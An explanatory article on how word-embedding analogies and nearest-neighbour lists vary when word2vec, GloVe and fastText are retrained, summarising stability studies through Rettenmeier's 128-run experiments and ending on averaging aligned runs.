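# The stability of word-embedding analogies across training runs

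## What an embedding analogy is, and what can change when the embedding is trained again

A word embedding is a table that assigns each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. A program learns the table from a corpus, a large body of text, without being given definitions of the words. In 2013 researchers noticed that some relations between words, called analogy relations, appear in such tables as arithmetic: the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man" nearly equals the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". Training usually involves random choices, so a second run on the same text can produce quite different numbers. Whether the analogy relations reappear depends on how the numbers are produced and on what counts as reappearing.

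### From neighbouring words to vectors

Word-embedding methods rest on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists proposed in the 1950s. It holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates it with "ongchoi", a word few English readers know. Because "ongchoi" appears near "garlic", "rice" and "delicious", as "spinach" and "chard" do, a reader can guess that it names a leafy green. Counts of nearby words capture the same kind of information. In the book's figures from Wikipedia, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and near "digital" 5 times, while "computer" appears near "cherry" twice and near "digital" 1,670 times. A word's full list of counts has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are three widely used methods that compress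 this information into a few hundred numbers per word.

Word2vec came out of Google in 2013. Its skip-gram version moves through the text word by word and adjusts each word's vector so that it predicts the words around it. Computing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every step would cost too much, so Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, put an easier task in its place, negative sampling. The program only has to tell a word that really occurred nearby from k "noise" words that it draws at random. For each real pair of words, training pushes up the value of

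log σ(w · u) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

Here w is the vector of the central word, u is the vector of the word that occurred near it, and n₁ to nₖ are the vectors of the noise words. The dot stands for the dot product, which is found by multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps that sum into the range from 0 to 1. A dot product of 0 gives 0.5, and a dot product of 3 gives about 0.95. The first term grows as w and u come to point the same way, and the other terms grow as w comes to point away from the noise vectors. If two words occur near the same words, their vectors move towards the same vectors u and end up near each other.

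Mikolov and colleagues suggest 5 to 20 noise words for a small corpus and 2 to 5 for a large one. They draw the noise words in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another is drawn only 8 times as often. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. Word2vec keeps only the central-word vector when training ends.

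*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) first counts how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole corpus. It then fits vectors so that their dot products, plus a constant for each word, approximate the logarithms of those counts as closely as possible, with less weight on rare pairs. An example in the paper shows why logarithms suit analogies. "Solid" is 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" is only 0.085 times as probable, and for "water" and "fashion" the ratio is close to 1. The ratio therefore shows which words distinguish ice from steam. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" can represent this ratio.

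FastText extends skip-gram by using the spelling of each word. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, give a vector to every string of three to six characters and add these vectors to form each word's vector. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the three-character pieces of "where" as `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`, with angle brackets marking the start and end of the word. The whole word, `<where>`, also counts as a piece. "Walked" and "walking" have several pieces in common, so they share part of their vectors even before training begins.

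### The vector-offset method

None of the three methods trains on analogies. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found them in the already trained vectors of an earlier kind of language model. They proposed that all word pairs in a given relation differ by about the same vector, called the offset. The predicted answer to "a is to b as c is to what?" is then the word, other than a, b and c, whose vector has the highest cosine with b − a + c. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle.

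Take vectors of only two numbers: man (1, 0), woman (1, 1), king (3, 0) and queen (3, 1.1). The offset from man to woman is (0, 1) and the offset from king to queen is (0, 1.1), which is close but not equal. For "man is to woman as king is to what?" the calculation gives

(1, 1) − (1, 0) + (3, 0) = (3, 1)

Queen's cosine with (3, 1) is 0.9996. King and man both reach 0.949 and woman 0.894, so the method would choose queen even if it didn't exclude the three input words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig also scale every vector to length 1 first. The toy example skips that step because man and king lie in the same direction. Scaling would make their vectors identical, so the target would equal the vector for woman, and only the exclusion rule would keep woman from being the answer.

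Now rotate everything by 90 degrees, which sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| woman | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| king | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| queen | (3, 1.1) | (−1.1, 3) |
| woman − man + king | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

Every row has changed, but queen's cosine with the target is still 0.9996, and all the other cosines are also unchanged. Rettenmeier (2020) gives the general proof in *Word Embeddings*, a Heidelberg master's thesis on this instability. A rotation multiplies each vector by a matrix A whose product with its transpose is the identity matrix. The two copies of A cancel in the dot product of two rotated vectors, so lengths and cosines stay the same.

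The same cancellation occurs in training. The formula above contains vectors only inside dot products, so a table of word vectors and a table of context vectors that turn together score exactly as well as before. Nothing in the text favours one orientation over another, and Rettenmeier observed that the space came out turned a different way on each run. Comparing the vector for "cat" in one run directly with the vector for "cat" in the next is thus meaningless until someone has lined up the two spaces. (Rotation is the harmless case: other transformations also leave the training score alone but do change angles.)

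### The 2013 analogy test

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the analogy test that became standard for English. It has 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Five categories, with 8,869 questions, are semantic: common capital cities, all capital cities, currencies, American cities and their states, and male–female pairs such as brother and sister. The other nine, with 10,675 questions, are grammatical ("syntactic"): adverbs formed from adjectives, opposites formed with a prefix (possibly, impossibly), comparatives, superlatives, present participles, nationality adjectives, past tenses, plural nouns and plural verbs.

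The questions are not fully independent, because many share a word pair. The team wrote lists of pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions, so 68 American cities and their states yielded about 2,500 questions. If the embedding places one city badly, many of the answers can be wrong.

An answer is correct only if the nearest word to b − a + c, excluding the question's own words, is exactly the expected one, so a synonym counts as a mistake. Analogy accuracy is the share of questions that an embedding answers correctly, and papers usually report it for the semantic and grammatical halves as well as in total. Results on the two halves can differ considerably. Bojanowski and colleagues report 74.9% for fastText and 70.1% for skip-gram on the English grammatical questions, but 77.8% and 78.5% on the semantic ones. fastText can use the letters that "walked" and "walking" share, but this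 doesn't help it relate Athens to Greece.

### What differs between two runs

"Training again" covers a good deal, from pressing the same button twice to starting over with other text. These are the main things that can differ:

- Starting values. Training usually begins from random vectors, and Rettenmeier ranks this first among the causes of instability. It does not hold for every tool. Regneri, Hoffmann and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI*, found that the original word2vec program always uses the same seed, the number that fixes its random choices.
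- The order of the text. Word2vec and fastText adjust their vectors while they read, in steps that shrink as training goes on, so an early document and a late one leave different marks. GloVe counts first, and the order of documents drops out.
- Subsampling. Word2vec skips many occurrences of common words at random. At the usual threshold of 0.00001, a word that makes up one thousandth of the text loses 90% of its occurrences. The program also varies the width of the context window at random from word to word.
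- Parallel threads. To save time, several processes work on different parts of the text and update one shared table. They do so without locking it and may overwrite each other's changes, as RARE Technologies, whose developers ported word2vec to the Python library gensim, explains. The outcome then depends on which process gets there first.
- The documents. Two samples from one source can differ by a few texts.
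- The corpus as a whole. Pennington and colleagues got better semantic scores from Wikipedia than from a larger collection of news, probably because so many of the questions concern cities and countries, which Wikipedia covers thoroughly.
- Hyperparameters, the settings that someone chooses before training. On a part of the 2013 test, word2vec's other version (which predicts a word from its context) scored 13.4% with 50 numbers per vector and 24 million words of text, and 50.4% with 600 numbers and 783 million words. Papers do not always disclose their settings: Novotný (2020) describes six undisclosed ones that make word-vector experiments hard to reproduce.
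- Software. In A2I2's *Implementation Details Are Coming to Kill Your Experiment* (2017), a team at Deakin University recounts running one gensim experiment twice on the same data and getting different results, because the library exposed a detail of how Python works.

People often overlook that training with several threads can produce different embeddings even when the seed is fixed. Regneri and colleagues trained word2vec five times on the same file with a fixed seed, no subsampling and 30 threads. On average, a pair of the resulting models shared only 75% of an item's five nearest neighbours. The study used products in an online shop as words and customers' clicks as sentences, so the percentage may differ for ordinary text, but multithreading can cause variation there too.

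Most stability experiments repeat one algorithm on one corpus, as *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies* (2018) points out. To separate the causes of variation between runs, Rettenmeier prepared the text in three ways. A fixed corpus keeps the same documents in the same order, so any variation comes from the randomness of the training method. A shuffled corpus changes the order of the documents. A bootstrapped corpus is drawn from the documents at random with replacement, so with three documents, one run might include the third twice and omit the first.

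Rettenmeier rightly rejects fixing every random choice as a solution. A deterministic program would return the same table every time, but that table would still be one arbitrary outcome among many, and its repeatability would make it seem more trustworthy than it is.

### Five kinds of stability

A claim that an embedding is stable may concern the coordinates of the vectors, the cosines between pairs of words, the lists of each word's nearest neighbours, the answers to single analogy questions, or the overall analogy accuracy. Some of these can easily change between training runs while others stay the same.

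Coordinates are the least informative thing to compare between training runs, because rotating the whole embedding changes them all without changing anything useful. Cosines between words are more stable. In Rettenmeier's first three runs of word2vec on shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia, the cosine between "cat" and "dog" was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782.

A word's neighbour list depends only on the ranking of the cosines, so small shifts can change the list when many words have similar cosines. Rettenmeier compares the neighbours of "momentum" in two runs and finds that eight of the top ten are the same. "Relativistic" falls from 10th place to 16th although its cosine only drops from 0.572 to 0.564, and "spin" falls from 12th to 29th as its cosine drops from 0.569 to 0.546. "Momentum" therefore looks fairly stable when judged by the cosines, but less so when judged by the neighbour lists.

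Answers to analogy questions also follow from cosines. With all vectors at length 1, a candidate d scores in proportion to cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c), so two runs with identical cosines must give identical answers, but nearly identical cosines can give different ones. For example, if "princess" is added to the toy vocabulary at (3, 1.3), its cosine with the target (3, 1) is 0.9962, and queen wins with 0.9996. If a second run moves queen to (3, 1.4) and leaves the rest in place, queen's cosine drops by about 0.006, to 0.9934, and the answer becomes "princess". An answer can also stay the same when neighbours change. King could lose half its neighbours, and the answer would still be "queen" as long as queen stayed closest to the target.

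Overall accuracy is calculated from thousands of such answers, so it can stay the same even when many of them change. Suppose two runs each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, but the second run gets ten of the first run's correct answers wrong and ten of its wrong answers right. Accuracy is 70% both times, yet 20% of the answers are right in one run and wrong in the other. Checking whether the next run will still complete "man is to woman as king is to" with "queen" therefore requires looking at that question individually.

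## Neighbour lists after retraining on the same text

Early studies of retraining looked mainly at neighbour lists, because historians and linguists had begun to use them as evidence. For example, researchers had trained embeddings on old and new books to trace how "gay" came to refer to homosexuality. Such a comparison only works if retraining on the old books would produce much the same list.

### Three identical models of Google Books

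Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, tested this on English fiction and German books from 1900–1904 and 2005–2009. The Google Books corpus supplies the text as strings of five consecutive words, 143 million of them for the early English period and 4.7 billion for the late one. For each condition they trained skip-gram word2vec three times with identical hyperparameters and compared the neighbours of every word. Their reliability measure is

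r@n = (1 / (t · n)) · Σⱼ |N₁(j) ∩ N₂(j) ∩ N₃(j)|

Here t is the number of words, and N₁(j), N₂(j) and N₃(j) are the sets of the n nearest neighbours of word j in the three models. The formula counts the neighbours that a word has in common across all three models, divides by n, and averages over the vocabulary. With n = 1, it is the share of words whose closest neighbour is the same in all three models.

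This is a strict standard. In the early English fiction, two models had "child" as the closest neighbour of "parent" and the third had "mother". "Parent" therefore scores zero, whereas an average over pairs of models would give it one third. These are the top-1 results with negative sampling:

| Text | 1 pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction, 1900–1904 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
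| English fiction, 2005–2009 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| German, 1900–1904 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| German, 2005–2009 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

After a single pass over the early English text, which was as much training as many published experiments used, the models gave the same closest neighbour for about one word in nine. The vectors had probably not yet moved far from their random starting values. Further passes helped, with diminishing returns, and Hellrich and Hahn chose four to six as the best compromise. Even in the best result in the table, the models did not all give the same closest neighbour for 43% of words. More text does not reliably improve agreement either. The late English period has 33 times as much text as the early one and shows more agreement, but the late German period has four times as much as the early one and shows no more.

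Accuracy hardly differed between models with the same settings. Hellrich and Hahn scored each model against human ratings of word similarity, and also tested the English models on the 2013 analogy test. They found the differences among the three models "negligible". Someone who retrained the embedding and checked only its test scores would not have noticed that the neighbour lists had changed. The similarity tests cover about 350 word pairs in each language, so most of the vocabulary could change without affecting the scores.

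Some disagreements are harmless. For "guess", two models gave "reckon" and one gave "suppose", and a historian would draw the same conclusion from either. The disagreement over "romantic" is more worrying. Its closest neighbour was "fanciful" in one model, "melancholies" in another and "lazzaroni", a name for the poor of Naples, in the third, even though "romantic" was more frequent than 94% of the vocabulary. Hellrich and Hahn concluded that such neighbourhoods are a doubtful basis for claims about what words meant, although an unreliable list can still carry some meaning.

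They expected better results from a method with no random steps. The method tabulates the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of words, then compresses the table by a fixed calculation. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. With their settings, the method's correlation with the human similarity ratings was only 0.35 for the early English fiction, compared with 0.51 for word2vec after ten passes.

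### When some of the documents change

An archive might easily have held a few more or fewer documents, and retraining on identical text does not capture this source of variation. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, therefore compared fixed, shuffled and bootstrapped corpora. Rettenmeier later used the same three preparations.

Antoniak and Mimno chose collections of a size that a social scientist might study: sports and music articles from the New York Times, posts from the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians, and opinions from the US federal appeals courts for the 4th and 9th Circuits. The algorithms were skip-gram, GloVe, the PMI method and latent semantic analysis, an older technique that records which documents a word occurs in and ignores word order. According to their slides, they trained 50 embeddings for every combination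 of algorithm, corpus and preparation, 3,600 in all. For 20 query words per corpus, they measured how much each word's cosines with other words varied across the 50 runs.

Shuffling the documents added little to the variation already present with a fixed corpus, but bootstrapping increased it for all four algorithms. The increase was smallest for the PMI method, which already varied most because this version subsamples common words at random. A fixed seed normally prevents this variation between runs, but Antoniak and Mimno removed the seed. GloVe and latent semantic analysis varied least on fixed and shuffled text.

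To bootstrap a corpus, a program draws as many documents as the collection holds, with replacement, so it misses about 37% of them and draws others two or more times. If a defendant's name occurs dozens of times in one court opinion and nowhere else, the sample either loses the name entirely or keeps every occurrence. Consistent with this, the variation shrank when Antoniak and Mimno drew single sentences instead of whole documents. It grew when they cut the corpus to a fifth of its size.

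Their most striking example is "pregnancy" in skip-gram embeddings of the 9th Circuit opinions. No word appears in the top ten of all seven runs they print. The first run's list includes "viability", "abortion" and "fetus", so a reader might conclude that the judges mostly connect pregnancy with abortion law. The fifth run has "incarceration" and "visit" near the top, which suggests prisons. The seventh has "stepfather", "groin" and "jaw", and shares no words with the first.

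The neighbours of "evolution" in GloVe embeddings of AskScience are much more stable. "Selection" comes first in all seven runs, and "natural", "convergent" and "evolutionary" also make every list. However, "human" and "humans" rank second and third in one run and are missing from the top ten in another. The two examples differ in word, algorithm and corpus, so the contrast has no single explanation. The court corpus has about 20 million words and AskScience about 15 million, so a shortage of text doesn't explain the court example's lower stability. The court corpus does have far fewer and longer documents, with under 10,000 compared with more than 300,000 in AskScience.

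Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, studied Wikipedia text in 26 languages and found that changing the seed altered neighbour lists about as much as drawing a new sample. Despite the apparent conflict, this is probably compatible with Antoniak and Mimno's result on the importance of documents, because the later study sampled sentences, which Antoniak and Mimno found less disruptive than sampling whole documents.

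### Averaging over bootstrap samples

Antoniak and Mimno recommend never relying on a single embedding to compare words. They suggest drawing multiple bootstrapped corpora, training one embedding on each, calculating the cosine of interest in every embedding, and reporting the average and spread. They average the cosines rather than the vectors, whose orientation differs from run to run. In the slides, they say about 20 samples are needed.

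If the runs vary independently, averaging a cosine over 20 of them divides its random error by the square root of 20, or about 4.5. A standard deviation of 0.02 between runs then leaves an uncertainty of about 0.0045 in the average. The researcher can also use the spread to judge when two candidates are too close to rank. The bootstrap cannot make up for documents missing from the archive, since every sample is drawn from it.

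Training time limits where repeated retraining is practical. Burdick and colleagues needed 13 seconds to train word2vec on one of their Wikipedia samples of 100,000 sentences, and 12 minutes to train GloVe. Each pass over the late English fiction took Hellrich and Hahn five days, and they called the computation needed to combine several models "exorbitant". Small corpora, which need repeated retraining most, are also the quickest to retrain on. Even so, the practice has spread slowly. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) reported that the vast majority of applications still relied on one estimate per word and ignored its uncertainty.

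### Which words are unstable

In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) asked what unstable words have in common. They measured neighbour overlap as the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that appear in both of two embeddings. For "international", the overlap averaged 40% across three word2vec runs on New York Times arts articles.

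They then took 2,521 words that occur in all seven of their text collections, six from the New York Times and one from the European Parliament. They trained word2vec, GloVe and the PMI method on each collection with five vector sizes, and fitted a regression that predicts a word's overlap between two embeddings from properties of the word, the texts and the algorithms. The regression accounted for 30% of the variance. Several properties mattered:

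- Part of speech. Numerals had an average overlap of 47%. Most other classes were between 25% and 31%, and punctuation marks came last with 22%.
- Subject matter. Two embeddings agreed more when their training text came from the same collection.
- Algorithm. GloVe was the most stable and the PMI method came close, while word2vec was well behind.
- Position in the text. Words that first appear late in the training text tended to be less stable.

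Wendlandt and colleagues stress position because it received the largest weights in the regression. They probably overstate its importance, since weights depend on the scale of each property, and leaving position out lowered the explained variance only from 30.1% to 29.1%.

A more basic difficulty in applying these findings to retraining is that the regression mostly describes why embeddings from different texts, algorithms or vector sizes disagree. Seven collections, three algorithms and five vector sizes make 105 configurations, and the regression's 27.8 million data points are every pairing of those configurations for every word. Only about one pairing in a hundred matches a configuration with itself.

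In *Predicting Word Embeddings Variability*, Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018) measured the effect of retraining alone by training word2vec five times with the same settings on each of three corpora of about 100 million words. On average, 16% to 18% of a word's 25 nearest neighbours, or about four, changed between two runs, though the number ranged from 0 to 17 across words. Neighbours were stable for groups of closely related words, such as relatives ("wife", "grandmother", "sister"), antibiotics and times of day. They varied more for proper nouns, words with many meanings and adjectives that go with almost any noun, such as "whole". For comparison, in *Towards Qualitative Word Embeddings Evaluation*, Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018) changed one setting at a time on one of these corpora. Even a small change, such as widening the context window from five words to six, replaced about a third of the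 neighbours.

FastText appears to be more stable than word2vec and GloVe. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, trained each method with five seeds on corpora of about 50 million words. Overlap was around 90% for fastText, but below 60% for both word2vec and GloVe even after 30 passes. This is probably because words with similar spellings share part of their fastText vectors whatever the seed, so the stability may come more from spelling than from meaning. GloVe or word2vec was still more stable than fastText for 37% of the vocabulary.

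The studies disagree about word frequency:

| Study | Effect of frequency | Words included |
|---|---|---|
| Hellrich and Hahn | English words of medium frequency are comparatively unreliable | at least 10 occurrences |
| Wendlandt and colleagues | a minor factor once other properties are known | those found in all seven collections |
| Pierrejean and Tanguy | very rare and very common words vary most | at least 100 occurrences |
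| Borah and colleagues | average stability rises with frequency, but varies widely at every level | at least 5 occurrences |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies label word frequency. Borah and colleagues divide each vocabulary into fifths, and the "very high frequency" fifth of their Wikipedia sample contains about 43,000 words. Pierrejean and Tanguy kept only about 27,000 words in total from the British National Corpus, which they divide into rare, medium and common. Many of the words they call rare may therefore count as very frequent in the other study. *Investigating the Stability of Concrete Nouns in Word Embeddings*, also by Pierrejean and Tanguy, reports negative correlations between frequency and variation, which would mean that common nouns vary less, but its text draws the opposite conclusion. Frequency alone is thus a poor guide to whether a particular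 word's neighbours can be trusted.

### Near-ties

Neighbour lists change so easily because many candidates have almost equal cosines. Hellrich and Hahn's three models gave "mice", "rat" and "cat" as the closest neighbour of "mouse". Suppose the cosines with "mouse" had been as follows in two runs (the numbers are invented):

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| mice | 0.640 | 0.636 |
| rat | 0.637 | 0.638 |
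| cat | 0.635 | 0.639 |

No cosine moves by more than 0.004, but the order of the three words reverses. The closest neighbour changes from "mice" to "cat", so a top-1 measure shows complete disagreement. If the same words had ranked 10th, 11th and 12th, the top ten would have lost "mice" and gained "cat". If "mice" had started at 0.700, the same shifts would have left it first. One objection to neighbour overlap as a measure of stability is that it depends only on whether a word crossed the cut-off, not on how far its cosine moved.

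Cosine similarities between words shift slightly from one training run to the next. Over five runs on the British National Corpus, Pierrejean and Tanguy found that "telescope" had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with "wavelength" and 0.62 with "lens", with standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.005 respectively. The gap of 0.05 is wide enough that these two neighbours would seldom swap ranks. Gaps can be much narrower further down a list, as they were among the neighbours of "momentum" in Rettenmeier's runs.

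The near-tie explanation also fits Pierrejean and Tanguy's results. Of the six properties they examined, the best predictor of stability was the cosine between a word and its closest neighbour, which accounted for about 20% of the variance. Words with a very close neighbour tended to keep their lists, presumably because few other candidates are close enough to displace the ones listed. This support is indirect, since Pierrejean and Tanguy did not measure the gaps between candidates. Some words with very close neighbours also varied a good deal.

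However, near-ties alone can hardly explain the "pregnancy" lists. The neighbours more likely changed from "fetus" and "abortion" to "stepfather" and "jaw" because the sample contains different court cases, which changed the counts of nearby words.

### From neighbours to analogies

Near-ties can also change analogy answers, as with "queen" and "princess" in the toy vocabulary. The neighbour studies did not track individual questions from run to run, so their results don't establish how often near-ties change answers.

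After one pass through early English fiction, Hellrich and Hahn's three models answered an average of 36% of the analogy questions correctly, with negligible differences between them, but gave the same closest neighbour for only 11% of words. Analogy accuracy can evidently hold steady while neighbours change. However, the totals do not show whether the three models answered the same questions correctly.

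The 11% also does not predict how stable analogies will be, because it is an average over a vocabulary of about 80,000 words, most of them much rarer than the words in the analogy test. Some of the test's categories may be unusually stable. Nationality adjectives and family nouns were among the most stable groups when Pierrejean and Tanguy changed the vector size, and the 2013 test has questions about both. But a stable group does not guarantee a stable answer. Even if "French", "Danish" and "Hungarian" are always among one another's neighbours, the method still has to pick the right one from several close candidates.

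One experiment, by Borah and colleagues, measured something closer to a relation. Their bias test compares two groups of words by their cosines with two other groups, and a score of zero means no difference. They tested mathematics and arts words against male and female names. Three word2vec runs on the same Wikipedia text scored between 0.25 and 0.49, while three fastText runs scored between 0.84 and 0.86. The word2vec association had the same direction in every run but was almost twice as strong in one run as in another.

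## Analogy scores over 128 repeated trainings

The neighbour studies trained each embedding a few dozen times at most and rarely tested analogies. For a 2020 thesis, Rettenmeier ran more trainings and more analogy tests, using skip-gram word2vec, GloVe and fastText on Wikipedia in seven languages, from Hindi (48 million words) to English (4.5 billion). Each method ran at least 128 times on each of Antoniak and Mimno's three text preparations (fixed, shuffled and bootstrapped). This produced more than 10,000 embeddings, all with 300 numbers per word.

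### How far the scores move

These are the analogy accuracies of fastText on shuffled corpora, in percent:

| Language | Words (millions) | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,501 | 73.74 | 74.83 | 74.21 | 0.21 |
| Portuguese | 489 | 55.42 | 57.67 | 56.52 | 0.42 |
| Polish | 469 | 55.44 | 60.20 | 58.16 | 0.78 |
| Czech | 225 | 61.60 | 64.36 | 62.90 | 0.55 |
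| Chinese | 215 | 52.55 | 59.50 | 57.01 | 1.25 |
| Finnish | 155 | 38.63 | 47.40 | 42.84 | 1.33 |
| Hindi | 48 | 16.07 | 18.24 | 17.06 | 0.46 |

(The thesis is inconsistent about Finnish. Elsewhere it gives 47.71 as the highest score and 1.51 as the standard deviation.)

The best and worst English runs differ by only 1.1 points, or about five standard deviations, which is the usual range for 128 draws from a normal distribution. The best Finnish run scored almost nine points higher than the worst, even though both used the same program, settings and documents.

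Part of that contrast comes from the length of the tests. The Finnish test has about 1,000 questions, so one answer changes the score by 0.1 points, compared with 0.005 points on the English test. If answers vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The English runs would then have had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, instead of 0.21, on a test as short as the Finnish one. A wide spread on a short test is therefore weak evidence that the embedding is unstable.

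Whether a single run is enough depends on the comparison. In English, fastText beats word2vec by 74.21% to 71.89%, and both have standard deviations of about 0.2 points, so practically any two runs would rank them correctly. In Finnish, word2vec leads by 45.69% to 42.82%, with standard deviations of 1.19 and 1.51. Assuming bell curves, someone who trained each method once would find fastText ahead about 7% of the time. Rettenmeier knew of no paper that had backed such a ranking with more than one run per method, and recommends reporting the mean and variance of at least five. (Evaluation settings, such as how many words may count as answers, can move scores further than seeds do.)

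Evidence from image classifiers suggests that training many times and keeping the best run may achieve little. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks that differed only in their seed to sort small photographs into ten classes, then split the 10,000 test images into halves. After 64 passes over the training data, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their lead was almost entirely luck with particular images. After short trainings, though, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. Embeddings usually get only a handful of passes, so the 64-pass result may not carry over to them.

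### The reduced PIP loss

To measure how much the geometry moves, Rettenmeier compares the cosines of the same word pairs in two runs. The measure adapts one that Yin and Shen introduced in 2018, the pairwise inner product (PIP) loss; "inner product" is another name for the dot product. With all vectors at length 1, it is

reduced PIP loss = ½ · √(average of (cos₁ − cos₂)²)

Here cos₁ and cos₂ are the cosines of one word pair in the two runs, and the average is over all word pairs in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three pairs, and their cosines changed by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, the square root would be 0.017 and the loss 0.0087. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so the factor of one half keeps the loss between 0 and 1.

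Two trainings are usually enough to estimate the loss, because it averages over so many word pairs. Rettenmeier computed it from a random sample of 20,000 words for all 120 pairings of 16 runs, and it barely varied between pairings.

### Instability from the method and from the documents

Rettenmeier uses the three kinds of corpus to separate two sources of instability. On shuffled corpora, any difference between runs comes from the method, while bootstrapped corpora add differences in the documents. If the two sources are independent, their squares add up, and the contribution of the documents is

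√(loss on bootstrapped corpora² − loss on shuffled corpora²)

The formula in the thesis omits the squares, but its figures include them. The results for Polish below are twice the reduced PIP loss, which makes them the typical difference in a cosine between two runs.

| Method | Fixed | Shuffled (method only) | Bootstrapped | Contribution of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.048 |
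| GloVe | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| fastText | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

Word2vec is the most stable method on fixed text, GloVe on shuffled text and fastText on bootstrapped text. For each kind of text, the methods rank in the same order in all seven languages.

Word2vec's lead on fixed text is probably an artefact of a fixed seed. Rettenmeier used the original program, which Regneri and colleagues found to start from the same seed every time. Runs on fixed text would then differ only because parallel threads interfere with one another. *Cross-Day Compatibility of Daily Item Embeddings* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, in which word2vec gave bit-for-bit identical results with a single worker process but not with several. A fixed seed would also help explain why shuffling more than doubled word2vec's instability here but added little in Antoniak and Mimno's experiments.

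FastText goes from least stable to most stable when the documents are bootstrapped, because it has the most instability from the method but by far the least from the documents. A likely reason for the latter is that fastText uses character strings, and a rare word's strings still turn up in other words if the sample drops half the texts that mention the word. The figures for individual words fit this explanation. With word2vec and GloVe, the documents contribute more instability for rare words than for common ones, but with fastText they contribute about the same amount at every frequency.

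Rettenmeier takes this as a sign that fastText better captures the whole language from a limited sample, and notes that fastText also has the highest analogy accuracy in every language except Finnish. However, the stability may again come more from spelling than from meaning. In Finnish, fastText was the most stable method on bootstrapped text but had lower analogy accuracy than word2vec.

### The case against neighbour overlap

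Borah and colleagues ranked fastText as the most stable method when only the seed changes, but Rettenmeier ranks it last on both fixed and shuffled text. The two studies used different texts, software and measures. Borah's team counted shared neighbours, which the thesis argues is a poor measure of how far a word has moved.

Whether a word counts as stable can depend on how many nearest neighbours are compared, which is an arbitrary choice. Rettenmeier ranked 1,000 words by the overlap of their two nearest neighbours and again by the overlap of their 50 nearest. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 for word2vec, 0.42 for GloVe and 0.29 for fastText.

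The main objection rests on a statistical model. Across runs, the cosine of a given word pair follows a bell curve quite closely, with its own mean and standard deviation. These are the figures for the three closest neighbours of "momentum" in English word2vec:

| Neighbour | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | Chance of being closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| inertia | 0.650 | 0.010 | 86.7% |
| momenta | 0.633 | 0.011 | 12.4% |
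| kinetic | 0.621 | 0.009 | 0.9% |

The probability that two runs agree on the closest neighbour is the sum of the squares of each candidate's chance of being closest, here about 77%. Predictions of this kind had correlations above 0.95 with the measured overlaps. Rettenmeier then repeated the calculation with the same standard deviation for every word pair, which ignores differences in how much words move. The correlations were still 0.97 to 0.99, so words differ in neighbour overlap mainly because their neighbours are more or less tightly packed. This confirms the role of near-ties, for which the earlier evidence was indirect.

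Neighbour overlap still depends on the overall amount of noise, so Rettenmeier goes too far in concluding that it is practically independent of how far a word moves. The test removes only the differences between words. If every standard deviation in the table doubled, the chance that "inertia" beats "momenta" in a given run would fall from 87% to 72%. Overlap is the right measure for a historian who wants to know whether a list will recur, but it shouldn't be used to measure how much noise a method produces. FastText's lists stay stable even though its cosines move more, possibly because spelling variants give many words a few neighbours that are well ahead of the rest.

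Whether an analogy answer changes also depends on the gap between the leading candidates' scores, as it did for "queen" and "princess" in the toy vocabulary. The reduced PIP loss measures the noise but not the size of these gaps, so it cannot predict how many answers will change.

### Averaging aligned runs

If each run is a noisy version of the same geometry, averaging several runs should remove some of the noise. Since runs may differ in orientation, Rettenmeier first rotates one run's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible (the orthogonal Procrustes problem), then averages the two vectors for each word. For more than two runs, the program averages them in pairs, then averages those averages in pairs, and so on. Aligning all runs to a single run worked badly because the result depended heavily on which run was chosen.

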